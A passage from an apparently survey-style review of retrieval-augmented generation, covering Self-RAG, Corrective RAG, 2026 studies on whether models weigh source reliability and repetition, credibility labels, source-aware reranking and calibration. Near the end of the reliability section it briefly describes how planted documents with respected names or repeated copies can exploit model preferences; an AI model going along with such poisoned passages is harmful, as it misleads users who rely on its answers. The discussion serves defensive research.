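The table shows four of the 2023 results, in percent. PopQA has questions about obscure people and things, PubHealth has health claims to mark true or false, and ARC has multiple-choice science questions. Citation precision measures how well the cited passages support the sentences that cite them, here on ASQA, a set of long answers.

| System | PopQA | PubHealth | ARC | Citation precision |
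|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, 13 billion parameters | 55.8 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 |
| Self-RAG, 7 billion | 54.9 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, same training data without tokens, plus retrieval | 48.7 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama 2 7B plus retrieval | 38.2 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT plus retrieval | 50.8 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 65.1 |

The third row separates the effect of the tokens from the effect of the extra training data. Most of the gain on ARC came from the data, since the model without tokens was only 1.5 points behind. Nearly all of the gain on citations came from the tokens, which makes sense because the support label checks whether a passage backs a sentence.

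Self-RAG also relied on its passages more than other models did. When it answered a trivia or PopQA question correctly, the answer was missing from the retrieved text only 2% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for three other models. This reliance makes its answers easier to trace, but it would probably also make the model follow a false passage, and none of these tests included one.

The labels can be wrong about the things they are meant to judge. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model named Sam Harris and cited a passage about Harris's essay *Lying*. It labelled the passage relevant and the answer fully supported, and rated the answer's usefulness 5. Human reviewers agreed with most of the labels in a small sample.

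### Corrective RAG

Self-RAG needs a specially trained generator. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) left the generator unchanged and added a model that evaluates the retrieved passages before generation. They trained this evaluator, T5-large (770 million parameters), to score each pair of question and passage from −1 to 1. In the training data, passages from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject were labelled 1, and similar-looking but irrelevant passages were labelled −1.

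Two thresholds turn the scores, usually ten per question, into one of three actions:

- **Correct**: at least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The system cuts the passages into strips of a few sentences, scores every strip with the same evaluator, drops those below −0.5 and joins up to five of the rest.
- **Incorrect**: every passage scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all, has ChatGPT turn the question into a few keywords, searches the web and picks out relevant paragraphs.
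- **Ambiguous**: anything in between. The system does both and combines the results.

Yan and colleagues chose the thresholds by trial for each question set. On PopQA they were 0.59 and −0.99, so the system discarded its retrieved passages only when every one scored below the lower threshold, almost at the bottom of the scale.

In Corrective RAG, "Correct" means that the search found something relevant. Yan and colleagues describe the evaluator as judging both relevance and reliability, but its training labels record only whether a passage was about the right subject. The method considers source quality only in its web search, which favors Wikipedia pages. That preference is the same for every question and doesn't affect the passages already in the collection.

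On PopQA, with the Self-RAG model as generator, plain RAG answered 52.8% of questions correctly and Corrective RAG 59.8%. Yan and colleagues also raised Self-RAG's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.8% by adding the corrective step. Plain RAG with web results reached only 53.8%, so web search alone does not explain the gain. Most of the gain seems to come from trimming the text. Accuracy fell to 54.2% without the step that selects strips of text, while removing any one of the three actions lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

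### Tests in 2026

Newer tests of the two methods give mixed results. Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026), in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, ran the original 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG on rare facts, such as where a little-known person studied. It answered 54.2% of questions exactly right, compared with 13.6% for Llama 2 without passages and 37.1% for RECOMP, a method that condenses the passages first. Their own pipeline reached 58.6% with a standard Llama 2 of the same size and no special training. The pipeline searched with several phrasings of each relation and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, summarise the results. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of Self-RAG's reflection tokens, but it does show that a system can match Self-RAG on this task without them.

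Corrective RAG's gain was smaller in a reproduction with free components. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used the original evaluator with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, as the generator. In a single run on PopQA, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 54.4%; with a Wikipedia search added, it was 53.2%. These differences are small enough that another run might rank the three results differently.

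In the reproduction, Yalavarthi analysed nine of the evaluator's scores token by token and found that they depended mainly on whether the names in the question also appeared in the passage. An accurate passage about the film *Titanic* scored low, probably because film titles were rare in the training data. On science questions, which seldom name a person, the evaluator chose "Ambiguous" 88.3% of the time. On questions about a person's religion, it mostly chose "Correct", yet only 5.0% of the 40 answers were right, possibly because the passages were about the right person but did not mention their religion. The score therefore measures relevance in a fairly narrow sense, and a high score does not mean that the passage contains an answer.

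*From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) reports a larger test, with 23,088 questions about company accounts. GPT-4.1-mini graded the passages and, when none seemed relevant, rewrote the query but did not search the web. This correction ran on 63% of the questions. The right document was among the top five for 65.8% of questions, compared with 69.5% for the hybrid of keyword and vector search the method started from, so the corrections seem to have lost the right document more often than they found it. A reranker, which reads the question and each candidate document together and reorders the list, raised the figure to 81.6%.

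Both methods also scored below simply giving the model the whole document in a test with GPT-5.1. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, used tasks in which the model has to learn unfamiliar rules from a long document. The model fully solved 22.55% of the tasks with the whole document in its input, 20.67% with a version of Self-RAG, and 19.00% with a version of Corrective RAG. These versions used prompts in place of the trained models. The document already contained everything needed, so selecting parts of it could only remove information. The result is evidence against filtering a document that fits in the context window, but it has little bearing on searches of large collections.

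### What current search agents kept

Researchers still use both methods as baselines, including in the *EvidentialRAG* experiments, but newer systems let the model control the whole search. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe Self-RAG as an early step in this direction because its model decides whether to retrieve and assesses the results. Later agents also choose the queries and sources and decide when to stop. Search-o1, for example, searches whenever its reasoning calls for it, and Search-R1 learned through reinforcement learning when to search.

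Rewarding only the final answer does not show which searches helped. Tang and colleagues list newer training methods that reward individual steps for adding information or avoiding wasted searches. Neither kind of reward depends directly on whether a source is trustworthy, and in tests by Zhou and colleagues, search agents were the easiest systems to mislead with false documents.

The corrective idea survives as a rule for when an agent should try again. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes an assistant for a scientific facility that scores each draft answer:

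score = 0.4 · ρ + 0.3 · g + 0.3 · c − 0.05 · n

In the formula, ρ is the relevance of the evidence, g is how well that evidence supports the draft, c is how complete the draft is, and n is the number of things named in the answer that the system cannot find in its knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The last term is an outside check that Self-RAG did not have, and it catches names that do not match the database. The formula has no term for the reliability of the documents.

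### Both methods on the bridge

In the bridge example, Self-RAG generates one sentence from the road authority's log, saying the bridge was closed to lorries, and another from a news item, saying lorries could cross. It can correctly label both sentences "fully supported", because each repeats its own passage. Both passages are relevant and both answers look useful, so if the labels are confident, each candidate gets the full 2.5 points from the tokens. Only p, the probability of the sentence, can then separate them. p could be higher for the log's sentence if the generator had learned to favour official records, but the tokens would not show this preference.

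The system picks the best candidate and does not add candidates together, so three identical news items count no more than one. This is right for copies, but the same rule applies to every passage, so a second, independent log would also add nothing. Copies can still gain an advantage if the newsrooms reworded the press report, because each version would get a slightly different score. With four otherwise equally good candidates, one of the three news versions would come out on top about three times in four.

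For true-or-false and multiple-choice tasks, Asai and colleagues instead added up each answer option's scores across the passages and chose the option with the highest total. If the bridge question were set as one of these tasks, "no" would receive three roughly equal contributions and "yes" one. This would favor the press report's answer because three newsrooms copied the report, just as simply counting passages would.

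Corrective RAG would probably choose the action "Correct", since all four passages name the bridge, the day and the restriction, and one high score is enough. The disagreement between the passages would not trigger a web search, even though another source would be most useful here. The system would then trim the passages, and the evaluator might drop a strip that credits the press agency or names the office that keeps the log, because it has little to do with lorries. The generator would receive the rest as flat context, possibly without the clues to who made each claim and who had copied whom.

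### Support by one passage and support by the whole set

Self-RAG's critique tokens record whether a single passage is relevant to the question, how well it supports a single sentence of the answer, and how useful the answer is for the question. They don't record whether the source is right, how the passages relate to one another, or how likely the answer is to be true.

The support one passage gives a claim is therefore different from the support of all the retrieved evidence taken together, which can be weaker than the labels suggest. This happens with the bridge, where one passage fully supports "yes" and another fully supports "no", and when several supporting passages are copies.

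Retrieved passages can also give more support together than any label shows. In the earlier wind example, the closure rule and the gust report imply a closure only when combined. Self-RAG can partly work around this because the generator's input includes the sentences it has already written, so it might state the rule first and then apply it to the gusts. But the support label for the conclusion would be based on the gust report, which does not mention a closure. The labels also don't reflect agreement between independent sources. Two independent notices about the library justify more confidence than one, but the label is "fully supported" in both cases.

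### Token probabilities as a form of uncertainty

A defender of Self-RAG could reply that the system does represent uncertainty explicitly, because every label comes with a probability. A support score of 0.5 gives readers a visible warning that flat context does not. The labels also catch real errors, which a system can then drop or flag. In one example, the model wrote that Rory Tapner, a British businessman, had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010, but labelled the sentence contradicted because the passage reported that he stepped down in 2015.

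This reply is partly right, but the probabilities are about the label, not the claim. The probabilities of two contradictory answers cannot add up to more than 1. In the bridge example, the model could give "fully supported" a probability of 0.95 for "yes" based on the log and 0.95 for "no" based on a news item. These add up to 1.9, so they cannot be the probabilities that the answers are true. The total score f is even further from a probability, since it can go up to 3.5. And because the critic learned from GPT-4's labels, a support probability is at best an estimate of what GPT-4 would have decided, and that estimate may not be calibrated.

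The system also discards much of the information it computes. From the bridge passages, it produces both a well-supported "yes" and a well-supported "no". A simple extra step could compare these candidates and report the conflict, but the search keeps only the best-scoring text.

The support probability could still be one input to a better calculation. Suppose there is a 0.95 chance that the log reports a closure, and that otherwise it contains nothing on the question. Since the log is right 90% of the time, it would raise the probability of a closure from 0.5 to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88. Self-RAG can supply the 0.95, but neither it nor Corrective RAG estimates the 0.9.

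## Evidence reliability: whether models weigh who is speaking

When a system has no estimate of how often a source is right, the generator has to infer this from any names, dates and track records in the passages. Experiments from 2026 tested whether models do this and whether it affects their answers.

### Reliability, reputation and wording

Reliability can describe a source, a single report or a method. The 90% for the road authority's log is the reliability of a source on only one kind of question. A single report can be more or less reliable than its source usually is. If rain has blurred half of the bridge's reference number in the log, the entry may concern another bridge, so a careful reader would trust it less than 90%. The reliability of a method is how often it leads to a correct conclusion, whoever uses it. A traffic counter is a more reliable way to tell whether lorries crossed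 a bridge than a resident's memory a month later. Medical reviewers grade studies partly by the reliability of their methods.

Reputation is what people believe about a source's reliability. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, point out that reputation may not match actual reliability and is little help with obscure sources. Persuasive wording is separate from both, because anyone can write a false report in the style of an official notice. A model that favours the road authority's log is judging reliability only if it does so because of the log's track record, rather than because its training text treats road authorities as trustworthy or because log entries sound official.

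### The weight a report deserves

As with the library notice, a report on a yes-or-no question should add ln(r / (1 − r)) to the log-odds of its claim, where r is the source's reliability. The log adds ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 in favour of a closed bridge, and the press report adds ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 in favour of an open one. The three news items are copies, so they count once, which leaves 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 in favour of closure, or a probability of 0.79.

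The weight is not proportional to the percentage it comes from. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, so its report should not change the reader's belief. A source that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its report that the bridge was open is evidence that it was closed. Near certainty, small differences in the percentage change the weight a lot. A source that is right 99% of the time gets 4.60, more than twice the weight of the log.

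A model that weighs reliability correctly therefore needs an estimate of r for each passage and a way to turn that estimate into a weight of the right size. It should also ignore features with no bearing on r, such as the order of the passages.

### Preferences among invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied which kinds of sources language models favour when nothing else distinguishes two claims. They gave thirteen open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one value, such as a date of birth. The models first chose between the two values with no source given. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source, such as a civil registry in a made-up town or a social media user, and measured how much the models' probabilities changed. Because the entities were fictional,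 the models could not already know the answer, and the uniform tables removed the influence of style. The models saw each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders.

Every model favoured a table with a source over a table marked as having none. Eleven of the thirteen ranked government bodies and newspapers above named individuals and social media users, and government bodies ranked first overall. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. This effect disappeared when the experimenters presented the same numbers as article IDs, so the models were not simply favouring larger numbers. A source's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

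These preferences are sensible guesses about types of source. The sources were invented and had no track record, so the experiment can't show whether a model's trust matches a source's actual accuracy, such as 90% or 70%. The preferences were also not very stable. When asked directly which source was more credible, the models mostly expressed the same preference more strongly, but they reversed it in 38 of 195 comparisons. Few models treated the conflict as unresolved. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the thirteen models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less when sources were attached.

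### Repetition against authority

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media claim and made the social media side look stronger in three ways. The table below gives the average shift in preference, in percentage points, compared with a single social media table.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Shift |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
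| One account, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, all thirteen models switched to the social media claim. In the third, they stayed with the government's claim, although that case has as many sources as the first. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. In the bridge example, three newsrooms printing the same report would have the same advantage as in the first case.

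This seems to conflict with the finding by Kawada and Kellis that exact repeats of a message had much less effect than a reworded second message. One of several differences between the experiments is that Kawada and Kellis used problems on which the models already tended toward one answer, while the models had no other basis for answering questions about the fictional tables.

An instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original order of preference. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition further by training Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the untrained model gave without one. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government table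 conflicted with a repeated table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

The training also made the models treat two accounts with separate tables more like two accounts above one table, where a second account hardly counts. This is a drawback, because if two people had each witnessed the event, their agreement should count for something. Schuster and colleagues also leave open whether the training works on realistic documents, where copies rarely match word for word. All of these models had to answer at once with a single letter, so the results may not hold for models that reason first.

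### Recency and stated reliability

Some passages carry an explicit warning about their quality. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) compared how well models use such a warning with how well they use a date. They generated an artificial risk level that moved between 0 and 1 over time, and described it with a list of timestamped readings and a short written summary. The two descriptions contradicted each other, and only one was correct. Seven open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, had to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5.

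In one set of 2,000 cases, the descriptions covered different periods and the more recent one was always right. In another set, they covered the same period, but one was damaged and the undamaged one was always right. The damaged description either was missing half of the readings or came with a note that it was based on partially corrupted data.

Most models lost more accuracy when they had to rely on the damage than when they had to rely on the dates, so Carletti and colleagues conclude that stated reliability is the weaker cue. In both sets, models generally did better when the correct description came last. A third set added a forecast from an external tool that always contradicted the correct description, and this caused the worst errors. The Qwen and Gemma models often scored close to zero when the correct description came before the forecast, while the Llama and Mistral models were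 less affected by it.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the readings left in an incomplete list may still be accurate. In one example, four of eight readings remain (0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16), and all indicate a low risk. The test was built so that the summary's answer, "high", counted as correct, but a careful reader could reasonably trust the readings instead. The written note is a fairer test, because a summary of corrupted data may be entirely wrong.

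### Recognising the better source and using it

A model may ignore reliability because it fails to notice which source is better, or because it notices but does not use this. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated these two causes by testing thirteen models on 500 fictional scenarios. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about which cabinet holds a reference binder. The text says that, when checked against trusted records, one observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight.

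Zhang and colleagues asked each model, in separate conversations, which observer had the better record and which cabinet the evidence supported. They then swapped only the observers' records and asked again. The swap effect is how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a claim when the better observer made it.

Taken at face value, the observers' track records give weights of ln(7) = 1.95 and ln(1) = 0. If nothing else favoured either cabinet, the better observer's claim would have a probability of 0.875, and the same claim would have a probability of 0.125 after the swap. Eight cases are a small sample, but adding an imaginary success and failure to each track record, a common correction, still gives estimated accuracies of 0.8 and 0.5. A model that used only the track records would change its choice every time they were swapped, a swap effect of 100 points. Zhang and colleagues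 do not mark either choice as correct, and each scenario also contains an earlier trusted record of where the binder was, so a smaller effect can be reasonable. An effect of zero, however, means the model ignored the track records.

The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns come from a separate test of reports that agree, and show how much more often a model chose a claim when someone repeated the same report, and when two speakers' reports came from separate observations instead of the same one.

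| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Swap effect | Repeated report | Separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | −2.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | −23.0 | 42.3 |

All six models almost always identified the better observer, yet the swap effect ranged from zero to the maximum. Qwen3.5-27B's effect was no larger in the scenarios where it had identified the better record both times, so a failure to identify it does not explain the result. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between rejecting a wrong proposal when asked to check it and adopting it when asked to solve the problem.

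Models did better on independence. Every model in the table gave more weight to two separate observations than to one observation relayed by two people. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to independence but hardly at all to track records. GPT-6 Sol followed track records completely, but when trials varied track records and independence together, its response to independence fell to only 0.7 points. It also chose a claim less often after the claim was repeated, which is an overcorrection, because a copy should leave the probability unchanged.

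As in the tests by Carletti and colleagues, more models used time as a cue than used reliability. The three 27-billion-parameter Qwen models had swap effects of 4 points or less, but changing the time of an event moved their choices by 44 to 70 points. The order of the text, which should not matter, moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points towards whichever report came last.

Knowing which source is better is also not enough to set a weight, because a model that knows only the ranking can pick a side but cannot work out whether to be 55% or 90% sure. When asked for the exact number of correct reports, Qwen3.5-27B got both observers' counts right only 54.5% of the time, and it never recognised when the two records were equal. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.3 did much better on both tasks.

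### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues next tried to get models to give the same evidence more weight by adding text just before the question. They compared five versions on three Qwen models across all 500 scenarios. The table gives the swap effect in percentage points.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant material of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
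| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports were independent and when the events happened. It included no numbers and no hint about the answer. Arranging the facts as a ledger made little difference to how the models used track records, but it increased the two larger models' response to independent observations by about ten points over the prose version. Most of the gain came from restating the facts and explaining how to use them.

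This is good evidence that a model can take reliability into account when answering from a flat context, provided that the text states the reliability and the model is told how to use it. It is weaker evidence that the model weighs reliability correctly. The two larger models still fell well short of 100 points, the smallest ignored track records throughout, and the rule made Qwen3.5-27B less sensitive to the time of events. Zhang and colleagues tested these additions only on Qwen models.

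### Source labels and credibility training

Retrieved passages rarely come with a record of how often their authors have been right, so a system that uses reliability usually has to add that information. The simplest way is to label each passage. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, labelled passages as high, medium or low in credibility and found that the models of the time made limited use of the labels.

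One of their tests had 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes. Between half and three quarters of the articles supplied with each question were fabricated to support a wrong option, and every fabricated article was labeled "low". The scores below are in percent.

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.0 | 27.9 |
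| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| ChatGPT | 23.1 | 40.8 |

Labels helped some of the models a lot, but the largest Llama model did worse with them. Pan and colleagues then trained three models on about 15,000 labelled examples, with explanations written by GPT-3.5 that referred to the labels. With labels in the prompt, the trained 7B and 13B Llama models scored 44.2% and 48.3%, and the trained Mistral model scored 61.3%. Part of this gain may come from fine-tuning in general, since a model with only ordinary fine-tuning scored 38.3% with the same labels.

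Even with every fabricated article labelled, the best model got more than a third of the questions wrong. The training also taught the models to follow labels rather than judge sources, because the labels in the training data came from the retriever's relevance scores. In the test data, a passage's label was the lower of two ratings, one for relevance and timeliness and the other for the source. A reliable page on a neighbouring topic and a false page on the right topic could therefore both get "low", and the model could not tell which problem a passage had. Three levels are also too coarse for the weights described earlier. If the log and the newspapers both counted as "high", the label would hide the difference between 2.20 and 0.85.

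### Reranking by a reliability prior

Another remedy changes which passages reach the generator. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a number for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here q is the question, d the document, and λ(s) the reliability prior for source type s. The prior is a fixed multiplier, not the probability that a claim is true. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set the values by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system retrieves fifteen documents by similarity, rescores them and keeps the top five.

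The test used 120 health documents and ten questions. The share of top-five results that were on topic rose from 0.48 to 0.72. However, the test defined "on topic" without regard to the source, so the gain mostly means that the better sources in this small collection also happened to be more relevant. A more direct measure is the share of top-five places that went to ten misleading documents the experimenters had planted. That share fell from 0.32 to 0.28, or from sixteen of the fifty places to fourteen, though it rose on two of the ten questions. The sample is too small to establish either effect, and the on-topic gain nearly disappeared when the priors were closer together.

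Multiplying similarity by reliability also lets a reliable source make up for a lack of relevance. A user post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, and a government page with a similarity of 0.45 scores 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.41. The government page ranks higher even if it barely addresses the question.

The prior has no further influence once the passages are in the context. With equal similarities of 0.8, the road authority's log would score 0.72 and the three news items 0.60 each. All four fit into the top five, so the prior only puts the log first. That order would count against the log with a model like Qwen3.5-27B, which favoured whichever report came last.

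Someone also has to supply λ, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that they never checked their values against independent evidence of credibility. Source type is only a rough guide to reliability, because a government body can be excellent on road closures and poor on other subjects. Searching only a curated collection is the crudest version of the same idea, because it assigns a prior of one to sources in the collection and zero to all others. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) observes that such a service can rely on its sources but cannot cover every question.

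Hwang and colleagues estimated reliability from the documents themselves. Their system answers a set of factual questions from each source separately, then takes a weighted vote on the answers. A source's estimated reliability w is the share of its answers that match the winning answer, leaving out questions it could not answer. The system turns w into a new voting weight, N·w − 1 for N sources, and repeats the process until the weights settle. In tests with simulated sources of mixed reliability, this beat ordinary RAG, simple majority voting and Self-RAG. However, this weight rises linearly with w, while the correct weight rises more steeply as w approaches 1. With four sources, a source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.6, and one that is right 99% of the time gets only 2.96.

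The estimate also relies on agreement as a sign of truth. If several newsrooms regularly reprint the same agency's reports, they will tend to win the vote and score highly for agreeing with one another, while an accurate log scores lower for disagreeing. The method could still work well where sources make mistakes independently.

### Well-known names, unknown sources and planted documents

A reasonable objection to all these remedies is that models already know a lot about real sources, and can't use that knowledge in experiments with invented ones. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, offer some support for this. They gave twelve models pairs of items with the same content under different real names, such as two news outlets or two journals. The larger models had strong preferences that depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England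 Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine but only 19% of the time for computer vision, a difference that a fixed prior for "peer-reviewed" would miss.

The models' preferences, though, reflect reputation more than reliability. The experiment recorded which source name a model favoured, not how often that source was right. The preferences could outweigh an article's content, and instructions to disregard them were largely ineffective. They also depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its usual name but 53% under its X handle.

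If a source is unfamiliar to the model, the text has to include the source's credentials. Khan and colleagues replaced names with facts such as a journal's citation index, a news outlet's age or its number of followers. The models used the citation index consistently, but some models favoured sources with fewer followers, and stating an outlet's age did not have the same effect as giving the equivalent founding year. A small local road authority has no citation index and perhaps few followers, so a model that relies on such credentials could easily undervalue the authority's log.

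Planted documents are a harder case because an attacker controls their text. The attacker can put a respected name on a false page or publish several copies of it, and the preference for known names and the effect of repetition would then help the false claim. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that planted documents with falsely elevated source labels were harder to keep out of the top five. A system can record the address it fetched each page from, which an attacker cannot change by editing the text. The generator can use that record only if the system puts it in the context, and the swap experiments give little assurance that every model would act on it.

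## Residual uncertainty: what remains in doubt after retrieval

Even accurate reliability estimates for every source would often leave a question partly open. With the correct weights, the evidence about the bridge gives a probability of 0.79 that it was closed to lorries, so a haulier who relied on many answers with that probability would be wrong about one time in five. An evidence-based answer should convey that doubt and, if possible, explain it.

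### Four reasons for doubt

Doubt can remain because the search found nothing relevant, the evidence is incomplete, the sources conflict, or the only source is weak. The table gives an example of each, again with a prior of one half.

| Reason for doubt | What the retriever returns | Probability of a closure | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Pages about other bridges | 0.5 | Search another collection |
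| Incomplete evidence | A rule that closes the bridge to lorries in high winds, but no wind reading | 0.5 | Look up the wind that day |
| Conflict | Two independent logs, each right 90% of the time, that contradict each other | 0.5 | Find out why they differ |
| Weak source | A resident's recollection, right 55% of the time | 0.55 | Find a better source |

An answer of "50%" would fit three of these four cases, although they call for different next steps. When there are two good logs, calling to ask whether one covers only the morning would probably help more than another search.

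In log-odds, the two logs contribute +2.20 and −2.20, which add up to zero. An empty search also adds zero, so the sum does not distinguish the two cases. The total amount of evidence, ignoring its direction, is 4.40 for the two logs and zero for the empty search. *Signed Evidence Flow* (2026) proves in general that the size of a net score does not determine how much evidence cancelled out. A system therefore has to keep two numbers to report both. For the bridge, these are a net weight of 1.35 and a total of 3.05.

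When a method scores a claim by subtracting contradiction from support, a score near zero can mean either ignorance or disagreement. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) acknowledges this problem in the checker it describes for scientific claims. Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for degrees of belief, avoids the problem by representing ignorance and conflict separately, as *InfoGatherer* (2026) explains. Conflict is common enough to matter. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the questions were unambiguous.

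### Signals of doubt from the generator

Flat context has no separate record of doubt, but the generator provides three signals of it. The first is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. The second is agreement among sampled answers. The system runs the generator several times with some randomness in word choice, and if 14 of 20 runs produce the answer that the bridge was closed, the agreement is 70%. The third is the confidence the model states as a percentage when the prompt asks for one.

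Token probabilities depend on wording as well as on content. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer. A model that splits its probability among them can therefore look unsure when it is not. Some sampling methods deal with this by grouping answers by meaning before counting them.

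Agreement among samples measures how consistently the model interprets its input. If a model strongly favours whichever report comes last, as Qwen3.5-27B tended to do, twenty runs on the same passages might all reach the same conclusion, even though reversing the order of the passages could reverse the answer. Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, since it needs neither repeated runs nor access to the model's internals, but a model can output any number, regardless of how likely its answer is to be correct.

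None of the three signals shows the reason for doubt. A token probability of 0.5 for "yes" looks the same whether the passages were irrelevant or contradictory.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

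ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a system gives ten answers. Six have a confidence of 90%, and three are correct, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The other four have a confidence of 60%, and three are correct, so the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten answers went into one bin, the average confidence would be 0.78, the accuracy 0.60 and the ECE only 0.18, because the underconfident answers would partly cancel the overconfident ones. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can change which of two methods looks better. A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative, so many studies also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly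 chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

### How passages change a model's confidence

A passage that agrees with a correct answer should make a model more confident, but it does so only sometimes. Yeh and Li took questions that a model answered correctly both with and without relevant documents, and compared the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in the two cases. Across three models and four question sets, the documents raised the log-probability significantly in seven of twelve comparisons, including all six on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but in none of the three on Natural Questions.

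Retrieved passages can also raise a model's confidence when they should not. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer questions from three retrieved Wikipedia passages and state their confidence. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever. The researchers cite earlier work that treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory.

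To find the cause, they gave two of the models one passage containing the correct answer, then added two passages, both of one kind. Irrelevant passages, and passages on the right topic that lacked the answer, both raised the average stated confidence. Passages that contradicted the correct one barely changed confidence but raised the ECE more than any other addition. The models seem to have chosen one answer and reported the confidence they would have had without the conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages, and the models were small, so this is weak evidence of how often larger models do the same with real search results.

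Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the behaviour. Averaged over the four models, putting rules for handling noisy passages in the prompt lowered the ECE from 0.405 to 0.350, and training on about 2,000 examples that followed the rules lowered it to 0.296. Under one rule, when passages contradict one another, the model should return to the answer and confidence it would have given without them. This is a reasonable defence against overconfidence, but it discards evidence. On the bridge question, the model has no prior information, so the rule leads to a confidence of 0.5 when the passages justify 0.79.

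### Accuracy and uncertainty across RAG methods

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, March 2026) is the largest benchmark comparing RAG methods on uncertainty. It covers eight methods and eight sets of questions, on subjects from health to programming. Because free-form answers are hard to score for uncertainty, Nguyen and colleagues made every question multiple-choice, with wrong options that a language model wrote to be plausible.

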